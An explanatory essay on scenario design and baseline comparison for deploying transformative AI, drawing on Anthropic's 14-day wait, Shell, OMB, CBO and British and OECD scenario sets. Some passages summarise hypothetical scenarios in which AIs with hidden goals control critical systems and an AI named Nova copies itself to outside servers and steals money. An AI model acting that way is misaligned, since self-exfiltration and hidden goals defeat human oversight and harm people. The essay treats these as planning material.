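# Scenario design and baseline comparison for the deployment of transformative AI

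## Scenarios, baselines and deployment pathways: the basic ideas

Scenario analysis is a method for thinking through decisions whose results depend on a future nobody can predict well. The analyst writes down several accounts of how things might go, works out where each choice would lead, and compares the results. With AI, the choices concern deployment, meaning whether a company puts a powerful model to use, for whom, how soon and under what restrictions. The comparison needs a reference path, called the baseline, against which to measure the others.

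Once a new AI model finishes training, for example, its developer can use it to help design the next one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the developer should wait first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what builders and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed, and that one of their choices is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. In late 2026, Anthropic decided, as an experiment, to keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training.

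Whether 14 days is a long wait depends on what it is compared with. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compared the wait with a future without it. If developers kept to the wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Lifland calls that non-negligible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the same promise with a full stop, and likened it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

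The two don't really contradict each other (Lifland also wants a far longer slowdown, starting with a pause). Lifland estimates how much difference the wait makes, and Häggström asks whether that difference is enough to keep the car out of the canyon. A comparison with a rival company that does not wait would give yet another answer, and an investor would probably ask for that comparison first.

### The vocabulary

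A scenario is a coherent account of how things could develop under stated assumptions, with no claim that they will. The American strategist Herman Kahn, who did much to establish the method, gave a similar description in *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967), where scenarios trace "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. The futurist Jerome Glenn uses a stricter definition. *Global Scenarios and Implications for Constructing Future Livestock Scenarios* (Glenn, 2006) reserves the word for a story with causes and effects that links the present to a future condition, and calls the numerical output of computer models "projections". Writers on AI rarely make this distinction, which does little harm as long as they state the assumptions behind their numbers.

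Readers often mistake a scenario for a forecast and overlook the conditions attached to it. A forecast, unlike a scenario, is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a range. In the discussions printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the scientist Roger Revelle recalled an official American report of 1935 that put the country's population at 165 million by 1990. The man in charge of the report had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said that "everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider." The low birth rates did not continue, and the population had already reached 190 million by 1965.

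A deployment pathway is a course of action for releasing, using or restricting AI over time that some actor is in a position to choose. "Wait before using the model" is not yet a pathway, because it leaves too much open. Two companies could both promise to wait 14 days and do quite different things. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes what has to be specified. The wait could last a fixed number of days or until the developer meets some condition. It could block release to customers, use inside the company, or the training of the next version. It could start at the first saved version of the model or at the last.

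The state of the world is what the chooser does not control, such as how fast AI capabilities grow or how far a foreign government will go to catch up. Whether something belongs to the pathway or the state depends on who is choosing. For example, a rival's release date is part of the state for Anthropic, even though the rival chooses it as part of its own pathway.

The remaining two terms are the counterfactual and the baseline. A counterfactual is what would happen, or would have happened, if the actor had chosen differently. The baseline is the path the analyst uses as the reference. The two are often the same, but an analyst may also use a baseline that nobody expects to occur, such as today's conditions continuing unchanged. Before a decision, both the chosen path and the alternative are hypothetical. Afterwards, people can observe the chosen path but have to reconstruct the alternative.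 If Anthropic waits its 14 days, nobody will observe what would have happened without the wait, so any claim about what the wait achieved will rest partly on a model or a guess.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The idea goes back to a definition that Holden Karnofsky gave in 2016. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, defines it as AI that causes significant and irreversible changes across all of society. The group also cites a definition from the research institute Epoch, which covers AI that would cause such a change if people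 deployed it widely. A model can therefore meet Epoch's definition as soon as its training ends, before anyone deploys it, whereas Karnofsky's requires the change to have happened.

### What AI can do, how widely people use it, and what that does to society

Much confusion about AI scenarios comes from treating a capability that exists as if it were already in wide use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Society begins to transform when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

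The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gaps can also be short, at least at the start. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software spreads over existing networks, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Convergence Analysis doubts that "adoption" is the right idea for AI agents that act on goals of their own, since the pace of change would then depend on the agents' goals and abilities. The history of electricity therefore can't establish how long the gap will be, but it does show that scenario writers need to state the gap as a separate assumption.

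People who leave it out can disagree without noticing that they are talking about different events. An engineer who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how far apart such answers can lie. Asked about machines that outperform people at every task, the respondents gave a median date of 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires that employers actually use the machines, the median was 2116. (Both dates are old, and some of the 69 years probably reflects the phrasing of the questions, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.)

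The question of waiting falls between the first two stages. No customer has the model yet, but the developer may already be using it to build its successor. A definition of deployment that starts with the public launch would miss this use, which is the one that Anthropic's 14 days restrict. Lifland's two milestones also concern what AI can do. A four-week delay in the ability to automate white-collar work could delay the effect on workers by four weeks, or by almost nothing if employers would have taken years to adopt the technology anyway.

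### Two traditions

Analysts of AI inherited their methods from two groups with different problems. The first group wanted to avoid surprise. Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s, in military studies at RAND. According to Glenn, he often used three scenarios: a surprise-free case that extended current trends, a worst case built on mismanagement and bad luck, and a best case built on good management and good luck. The aim was to weaken the habit of assuming that current trends would continue, and to find the branching points where a critical choice could change the course of events. When critics complained that scenarios lose touch with reality, Kahn answered that nobody uses them to predict, and that history tends to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible.

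According to Glenn, Kahn thought that the biggest surprise of all would be for the surprise-free scenario to occur. Readers nevertheless took it for a prediction and made decisions accordingly, which could by itself make the scenario come true. Later futurists therefore dropped it, and some planners wrote sets of four futures with no business-as-usual case.

The best-known application came from Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that forecasts are a problem because they are right most of the time. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so people learn to trust forecasts that then fail when conditions change, which is when they are needed most. Wack's first attempts at an alternative also failed. In France, the planners combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's policy on the oil market,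 to produce four scenarios, but managers could not use them to make decisions. Managers had the same reaction to a set of scenarios for the whole company.

The scenarios improved in 1972, after the planners had studied what each oil-producing country stood to gain. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The team then built a family of scenarios in which supply was disrupted and prices rose steeply around 1975. They added a second family in which there was enough oil, to show managers what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. One of these scenarios required three very unlikely conditions: great discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. The actual shock came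 in the autumn of 1973, earlier than in the scenarios.

Textbooks describe this tradition as using several futures without favoring any, and Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise stresses that planning at Shell was never really about prediction. In Wack's own account, however, he considered the first family of scenarios more likely. He also called a surprise-free scenario "essential in the package", because managers who cannot find their own outlook in any of the scenarios will reject them all. The planners still avoided judging a strategy by a single future. They asked Shell's operating companies to test their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios and then against a milder one.

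The second group, the policy analysts, starts with a particular measure and asks what it would change. In the United States, federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and the White House budget office (OMB) issues guidance on how to do it. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) has a separate section on developing a baseline. The Trump administration withdrew that edition in early 2025, and according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2003 edition then came back into force. The agency describes the world without the rule, describes it again under each option, and reports the differences. Because every option is compared with the same baseline, an official can rank them, and changes that would have happened anyway are not counted as effects of the rule. However, an error in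 the baseline distorts every comparison.

Both groups have had trouble getting people to act on their results. Some months after the 1972 presentations, Wack found that at most a third of Shell's important decision centres were preparing for the disruption. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that scenario planning took root at Shell only with training, coordination and a redesign of the company's planning system. On the government side, The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes a memo under which White House reviewers are in effect to disregard findings that deregulation is costly.

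The two traditions were never wholly separate. In *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Kahn describes a procedure in which the analyst extends current tendencies and then examines how various policies would alter the result, which is a form of baseline comparison. People who study AI need both scenarios and baselines. The pace of progress is so uncertain that any single reference path may be obsolete within months, which is a reason to work with several futures. But a developer cannot decide whether to wait from a set of futures alone. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem with forecasts, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would raise or lower that chance. They recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how the expected timeline shifts under different policies, and combine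 the answers with scenario planning.

### The elementary comparison

In its simplest form the comparison is a subtraction:

effect of a pathway = outcome on the pathway − outcome on the baseline

Take some invented numbers. The outcome is the month, counted from today, in which AI first does all of a laboratory's research. If the laboratory waits 60 days before using each new model, the milestone comes in month 26. If it uses each model at once, the milestone comes in month 24. But perhaps the laboratory would have spent several weeks on security checks in any case, so that even without the rule the milestone would come in month 25. The two baselines give:

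- against immediate use: 26 − 24 = 2 months of delay
- against use after the usual checks: 26 − 25 = 1 month of delay

The waiting rule and the milestone date are the same in both lines, but the effect is halved because some of the waiting would have happened anyway. Supporters of the rule will be tempted to use the first baseline and opponents the second, and both can do so without getting any fact about the rule wrong. The milestone date under the rule can change just as easily. If researchers spend each wait preparing experiments and run them all on the day it ends, the milestone might come in month 25 instead of 26, which would also reduce the delay against immediate use to one month.

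Both terms also have to come from the same state of the world. Suppose the figures of 26 and 24 belong to a world of slow progress, and that in a fast one the milestone comes in month 13 with the wait and in month 12 without it. The wait then delays the milestone by two months in the slow world and one in the fast. Comparing waiting in the slow world with not waiting in the fast one gives 26 − 12 = 14 months, nearly all of which comes from the difference in the pace of progress rather than from the rule. Anyone who compares the years before a policy with the years after it risks the same mistake, because the pace of progress may have changed for other reasons.

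The effect can differ in each possible state of the world, so a single figure can only summarise the effects. For example, Lifland estimates that a longer wait of 60 to 90 days would have a median effect of about two months on the automation of AI research, with a wide spread.

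## Defining the pathways and building the set of scenarios

To repeat the subtraction in several states of the world, an analyst needs a table with a row for each deployment pathway and a column for each state. The analyst builds it by naming the decision-maker and listing its options and the uncertainties it cannot control. The analyst then pairs each option with each uncertainty and removes any combination that could not occur.

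The decision-maker comes first because both lists depend on it. Suppose that the laboratory of the earlier example can use each new model at once, wait 14 days or wait 60 days. It does not control its main rival, so the analyst might make one column for "the rival waits" and another for "the rival does not wait". But perhaps the rival will wait only if the laboratory does. In that case the laboratory's own choice decides which column it ends up in, and the columns do not describe states of the world at all. What the laboratory cannot influence is how the rival responds, so the columns should describe that instead:

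| The laboratory's pathway | The rival copies the laboratory | The rival never waits |
|---|---|---|
| Use each model at once | Neither waits | Neither waits |
| Wait 14 days | Both wait 14 days | Only the laboratory waits |
| Wait 60 days | Both wait 60 days | Only the laboratory waits |

The analyst can now subtract within each column, because changing the pathway no longer changes the state. If AI progress could also be slow or fast, the table grows to four columns and twelve cells.

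### Morphological analysis

The number of columns rises quickly. Five uncertainties with two possible answers each give 32 states, and nine give 512. Many of these states make no sense, and morphological analysis can find and remove them. The analyst lists the possible answers for each uncertainty, checks whether each pair of answers to different uncertainties could both be true, and removes every state that contains an impossible pair. With nine uncertainties, there are only 144 pairs to check, and each impossible pair rules out 128 of the 512 states.

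The British government's science advisers used the method in 2023 to build a set of scenarios about AI in 2030. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team began with five "critical uncertainties", meaning important factors that could go either way. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations, and 13 of these passed tests for plausibility and coherence. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The eight they left out had also passed the tests, so a future missing from the set may still be possible.

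The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explains its omissions in more detail. Its team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. They ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. They also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse. They did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore can't use the remaining combinations to judge how dangerous open models are, because the team included large-scale misuse in every combination with powerful open models.

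Two of the Centre's four published exclusion rules do not match its own definitions. As coded, the rule about open models removes the worlds the team wanted to keep, those in which safeguards against misuse fail. Another rule says that, without a treaty, one developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China is narrow. This second rule makes sense if "narrow" means less than a year, as it does in the list of questions. But the explanation of the rule defines it as at least a year, in which case both conditions could easily be true. These may only be slips in the write-up, and outsiders can spot them because the Centre published its rules.

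The four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team narrowed these to about ten by grouping similar cases and discussing which ones policymakers most needed to see. Morphological analysis can identify combinations that contradict themselves, but choosing among the rest takes judgment.

### Where the choices go

The simplest sets have four scenarios, made by crossing two factors. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses advances in AI with the readiness of the workforce. But readiness is partly a choice, since employers can train their staff and governments can pay for courses. An employer deciding whether training is worth the money will find that some of the scenarios already assume a prepared workforce.

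One way to avoid this is to vary only what AI can do. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI in each trajectory on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. They also estimate the longest programming task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI will be able to complete in at least half of attempts in mid-2030. Their estimates are 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

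A labour ministry can use these trajectories to check whether its retraining scheme would cope with much more capable AI, and for that purpose the reason for the progress hardly matters. The trajectories are less useful to a government considering a deliberate slowdown, because Hobbs and colleagues mention policy only as one possible cause of each. Progress might stall because the technology reaches its limits, because investors lose interest, or because "policy deliberately or unintentionally stalls development". Comparing the slow trajectory with the continuing one can suggest how valuable slower progress would be, but not whether a given law would bring it about or what drawbacks the law would have.

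(The lowest trajectory is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that a stall would leave AI at about double the task length of that time. The Government Office for Science gives a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month in which the OECD published the paper. AI had thus already passed the 4 hours that the paper gives for a stall lasting until 2030.)

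The British set includes choices but leaves out those of one actor. The edition of June 2026 has six critical uncertainties:

- capability: how fast AI improves
- distribution and model access: who controls the leading models and who can use them
- security: whether AI stays under control, and how much harm people do with it
- adoption: how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement: whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them
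- global cooperation: how far countries work together

Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but the team separated the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. They kept the 2023 method but rewrote all five scenarios. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", it accelerates until AIs with their own hidden goals control critical systems.

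The Government Office for Science offers the set as a "shared baseline" for planning across government, but leaves out any policy intervention by the British government. Its earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), did the same under the label "policy off". The approach has a precedent in climate research. The scenarios published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, included no new explicit climate policies, according to the IPCC's *Working Group III* report. Leaving policy out lets a department add its own policy to each scenario and see the difference without counting the policy twice. The drawback is that nobody expects the baseline to occur. In the 2024 edition, the office itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

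The scenarios still include choices made elsewhere. In "Take-Off", the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, which lets close allies use its best systems only after several months. A minister in London can take these choices as given, but an official in Washington could not use the scenario as a baseline, because it already contains decisions that the official's own government would make.

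Even Britain's own choices are hard to keep out of the scenarios. When the health department adapted the set, it reinterpreted "global cooperation" to include whether the United Kingdom builds its own AI or buys it from abroad, which is largely the British government's decision. A health official who tests a plan against this version is therefore partly testing it against what other British officials might decide, and could mistake a policy the government can change for a fact the health service must adapt to.

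In the British scenarios, capability alone does not determine what happens to workers. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" share a capability trajectory, but one has an economic boom with many new jobs and the other has recession-level unemployment. The two also differ in how much autonomy people give AI, how far countries cooperate and who receives the profits, so comparing them cannot show which of these factors causes the unemployment. An analyst would have to change one factor at a time to find out.

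The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (July 2025) thoroughly mixes choices and circumstances. It has five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Diplomacy", an AI system called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals or swindles about $140,000 before its developer and the American authorities shut it down. The scare brings governments together, and the United States and China later agree to restrict the release of more capable models. In "Arms race", the two countries build secret state-backed projects, and neither can reliably check what the other is doing.

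The comparison does not show that cooperation leads to better results than racing, because the governments also face different circumstances. Those that cooperate have had a frightening incident that did little damage, while those that race cannot verify one another's promises. A fair test would need two further scenarios, one in which governments keep racing after an incident like Nova's and one in which they cooperate without being able to verify anything. The Centre's method also mixes governments' choices with their circumstances, since its nine questions about the world cover both an international treaty and the rivalry between the United States and China. The treaty as defined needs the European Union's signature, so officials in Brussels partly decide the answer to that question themselves.

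The two endings of "Diplomacy" make a better comparison. Both follow the same history up to early 2029, including the American-Chinese agreement on releases. In "Licensed utopia", researchers then learn to detect when a model is deceiving them, and six months later they announce a way to stop models from scheming. In "Unstable pause", new models no longer reason in text that people can read, safety research falls behind, and the two governments drift back into competition. So the same agreement can end well or badly, depending largely on technical luck. The agreement also contributes to the second ending by keeping outside researchers away from the models they are trying to make safe. A negotiator could conclude that a ban on releases should come with access for these researchers.

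### How many scenarios to use

Each scenario adds work for the analyst and the reader, and with three pathways, five scenarios already mean fifteen outcomes to estimate. The IPCC's 2000 report contained 40 scenarios, as Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues note in an editorial essay, but grouped them around four storylines. The IPCC wanted the smallest number that would still make policymakers test their plans against a wide range of futures, according to its *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications*. The Centre for Future Generations merged scenarios when changing a single factor did not alter what they meant for decisions. Similarly, if every pathway has much the same effect in two scenarios, one of those scenarios can be dropped.

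The IPCC also chose four scenarios because an even number has no middle one. Readers are used to forecasts with a margin on either side, so they can easily take the middle of three scenarios as the best estimate and the outer two as the margins. Kahn's three scenarios had this form, and the Anthropic Institute also has three economic scenarios. A single detailed story, such as the AI 2027 scenario, is even easier to mistake for a forecast.

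Readers can still find a forecast in the middle of an even number of scenarios if the scenarios lie along a single line. The OECD's four trajectories run from no progress to very fast progress, and when Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected, the answers matched the middle two. The British set has five scenarios, and the third, "Augmented Growth", has continued progress and broadly balanced scores. The team added it to give a fairer picture of risks and opportunities, but a minister reading quickly could easily take it for what the government expects. Varying several things at once helps, because then no scenario has to lie between all the others. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", for instance, have the same slow progress but differ in who controls AI and how much harm it does. The alternative is to state how likely each scenario is, which most authors refuse to do.

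### Whether to attach probabilities

Climate researchers disagreed in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* report had given none and warned that none of its scenarios was a central estimate. Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, arguing that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the IPCC's scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they held that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

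The best argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that decisions depend on them. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion, prevents a loss of £20 billion if AI takes off, and achieves nothing otherwise. In expected money alone, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 5 percent. Hearing that a take-off is "plausible" does not help a minister much, because the minister still has to accept or reject the precaution, and either choice implies a view about the odds.

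If the experts give no odds, other people will supply their own. A reader who treats all scenarios as equally likely will put the chance of accelerating progress at 20 percent after reading the British set, where it happens in one of five scenarios, and at 25 percent after reading the OECD's. These figures differ only because the two sets divide up the future differently. The IPCC's refusal to give odds did not prevent misunderstanding either. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) describes a confusion that spread to popular media such as The Economist.

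Authors' own views about what is likely also tend to show in scenario work. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work, yet one of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". In its "Open Frontier" scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level. Readers can infer that the office thinks this scenario unlikely, but not how unlikely. The health department assumed high AI capability and used only the three scenarios without a slowdown. It therefore did not test its plans against disappointing AI, and never had to say how likely that outcome would need to be before leaving it out became a mistake.

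Opponents of assigning probabilities can answer that there is little evidence to base them on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but no comparable record exists for transformative AI. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions, which is why the paper gives no likelihoods. Publishing probabilities could also lead planners to focus on the likeliest future and neglect the rest, a habit Wack tried to break at Shell. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter to Nature, recommends looking for measures that work across many scenarios and leave room to change course. Decision-makers can adopt such measures without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

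A further objection to giving probabilities is that people react to them. *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) describes such reactions as largely unpredictable. If a trusted institute put the chance of an AI arms race at 80 percent, governments might start to arm. If it said 5 percent, they might neglect the talks keeping the chance low. For the governments in the race, the figure would also be a forecast of their own behaviour. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each outcome.

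This objection is strong against assigning a probability to "Arms race" as a whole, because that scenario consists largely of government decisions. It is much weaker against assigning a probability to AI progress slowing for technical reasons, which governments don't decide. An analyst who has kept the choices in the rows can assign probabilities to the columns alone. Dessai and Hulme, who think the usefulness of probabilities depends on context, see promise in a similar compromise that combines scenarios with conditional probabilities. For example, an analyst could estimate how likely a take-off is if no government intervenes.

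The probabilities need not be exact either. In the example of the £1 billion precaution, the minister only has to know whether the chance of a take-off is above or below 5 percent. If the experts' estimates range from 10 to 60 percent, all of them favour buying the precaution. If the estimates range from 1 to 20 percent, the minister has to find out why the experts disagree.

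## Choosing the baseline

After drawing up the table, the analyst has to choose a baseline to subtract from each cell. There are six common baselines, and the choice between them can affect the result more than anything in the pathway itself.

Take an invented example. A government is considering fast deployment, which means putting AI into public services at once and removing the rules that slow down private firms. The analyst expects this to bring the country's output to 120 in 2030, on an index where today's output is 100. Five of the baselines give five different effects:

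| Baseline | Output in 2030 | "Effect" of fast deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 108 | 12 |
| AI use frozen at today's level | 110 | 10 |
| Current trends continued | 116 | 4 |
| Most likely future, including expected policy | 113 | 7 |
| Rival pathway (careful deployment) | 117 | 3 |

The sixth candidate, current law continued, would also give 116 here, provided that no law affecting AI starts or expires before 2030.

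### A world without AI

To measure AI's total contribution to the economy, one has to compare the economy with one that has no AI, as the Anthropic Institute does. This baseline also stays the same when forecasts of AI adoption change, as they do every few months, while baselines that include AI have to be revised.

A baseline without AI is a poor guide to decisions, however, because no government can choose it. In the example, current trends already lead to 116, so 8 of the 12 points would come from AI without the new policy, and a minister could credit the policy with only the other 4.

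A world without AI is also harder to construct than it looks. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, according to the International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Without AI, investors would have put at least some of this money into other things. Other buyers of memory chips would also have paid less, because data centres have helped to drive up the price. An analyst who removes the data centres from the baseline and puts nothing in their place will overstate the value of AI.

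### AI use frozen at today's level

A frozen baseline is the right one for estimating what the further spread of AI would add. It is appealing because the analyst can measure today's level instead of forecasting it. At least for productivity, it is currently close to the no-AI baseline. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has so far had only a small effect on productivity across the economy. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

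It is less clear what the analyst should freeze. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI little or not at all. Freezing the share of firms that use AI would therefore still allow an enormous increase in use, because light users could become heavy ones. If the analyst freezes the number of requests instead, energy use could still grow, because a video request or a long task for an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, according to the IEA. The analyst also has to decide whether use remains at today's level if firms switch to better models but keep the same number of users and requests.

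A freeze in AI use would also reduce investment. Companies are building data centres partly for the demand they expect, so much of the construction would stop if everyone knew that AI use would never grow. A baseline that freezes use but keeps the construction boom assumes that investors are paying for capacity that will not be used. The analyst can still use it as an accounting device, but should not present it as something that could happen.

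### Current trends continued

Governments often want to know whether a policy would change the course they are already on. Extending the current trend requires little theory, and others can easily check the calculation. But the analyst still has to choose which trend to extend, and the baseline depends heavily on that choice, as the electricity use of data centres shows.

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. At that growth rate, they would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew faster, by 50 percent, and at that rate would be more than seven times as high by 2030. The IEA expects it only to triple, and expects all data centres together to use 950 TWh, because it thinks builders cannot get equipment and power quickly enough. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines,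 transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks.

A worldwide limit of 1,000 TWh on data centres' electricity use in 2030 would save about 60 TWh compared with the 17 percent trend, but nothing compared with the IEA's projection, which is already below the limit.

A trend also includes the effects of past policy. If data centres grew quickly in a period of generous permits and tax breaks, an analyst who extends that growth is assuming that the permits and tax breaks will continue. (The no-slowdown baseline, on which nobody deliberately slows AI development, is a relative of this one, but it allows progress to speed up or slow down for other reasons.)

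### Current law continued

To show legislators what a bill would change, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills would cost, compares each bill with current law. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the agency projects the federal budget for ten years on the assumption that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, without trying to predict how Congress will amend them. Some of the rules for these projections come from a 1985 law, and CBO worked out others with the budget committees.

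The main advantage of a current-law baseline is that it lets CBO stay out of politics. CBO publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, and it could hardly remain nonpartisan if each one required a guess about what Congress would do next. It does forecast the economy, aiming for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO 2026). Because the choices of Congress are held fixed, the baseline as a whole may describe a future that nobody expects. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* says that the projections are "not intended to be a prediction of budgetary outcomes".

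Even a "current law" baseline does not follow the law exactly. CBO expects Social Security's retirement fund to run out in 2032, according to the AEI, a think tank in Washington. The law would then no longer allow full pensions, but the baseline still includes them, according to the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for balanced budgets. *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, describes such departures as deliberate. Lawmakers wanted a useful benchmark for judging changes in the law, and a strict reading would not always have provided one.

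CBO includes AI among the economic conditions in its baseline. Its February 2026 outlook (CBO 2026) projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion for the year and a rise in federal debt from 101 percent of GDP to 120 percent in 2036, and it assumes that wider use of generative AI will make productivity grow faster. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, put this boost at only 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade, which adds up to about 1 percent after ten years. CBO based its economic forecast on developments up to 3 December 2025, so the outlook doesn't reflect any AI progress in 2026. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, said in an interview published by Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost, though he doubts that anybody can know the right figure.

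The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects economic growth of 3.0 percent a year, much higher than CBO's projected average of 1.8 percent for 2027 and 2028. If both rates lasted for ten years, the economy would end up about 12 percent larger at the White House's rate. Switching from one forecast to the other therefore changes the baseline by far more than all the AI effects CBO includes in its forecast.

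A current-law baseline can also make a political choice look like an effect of AI. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year more than CBO assumes, federal debt after thirty years would be about 136 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, the law ties the pensions of people who have already retired to prices, so they would fall further behind workers as wages rose. Congress would have to accept this slower growth in spending for three decades, although in the past it has kept federal revenue and much of federal spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may prove "at least partly illusory".

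Temporary laws cause a similar problem, because a current-law baseline treats letting them expire as doing nothing. An enlarged tax credit for health insurance was due to end in December 2025. CBO's *Estimated Effects on the Number of Uninsured People in 2034* (2025) estimates that 4.2 million more people would be uninsured in 2034 if the credit ended than if it were extended permanently. CBO's estimate for the large budget bill then before Congress leaves these people out, because they would lose their insurance under existing law. Similarly, if a legislature let a temporary AI safety rule expire, the official estimate would show no effect, but if it renewed the rule, the estimate would show a new burden on industry.

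### The most likely future

Federal regulators in the United States follow a different rule from CBO's. Circular A-4, the White House guidance now back in its 2003 edition, asks an agency for its best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. The agency should consider how the market will develop, what other regulations are changing and how far firms comply with the ones they already have. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a big difference, it should consider reporting the results against more than one. (Cordes (2026), one of eight outside experts who reviewed the withdrawn 2023 edition in draft, thinks that research had moved on enough by then to justify a substantial update.)

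This kind of baseline excludes from a rule's estimated effect anything that would have happened anyway, such as the security checks in the earlier laboratory example. It is also the natural choice for planners, who have to prepare for what will probably happen.

However, the analyst has to forecast politics as well as technology, and readers may not notice. In the invented example, output in the most likely future is 3 points below the trend because people expect a licensing law that would slow adoption. Of the 7 points credited to fast deployment, 4 come from deploying faster than the trend and 3 from avoiding the licensing law. The analyst also has to check whether fast deployment would avoid it. If the law passed anyway and held output under fast deployment to 115, the effect would be 2 points instead of 7.

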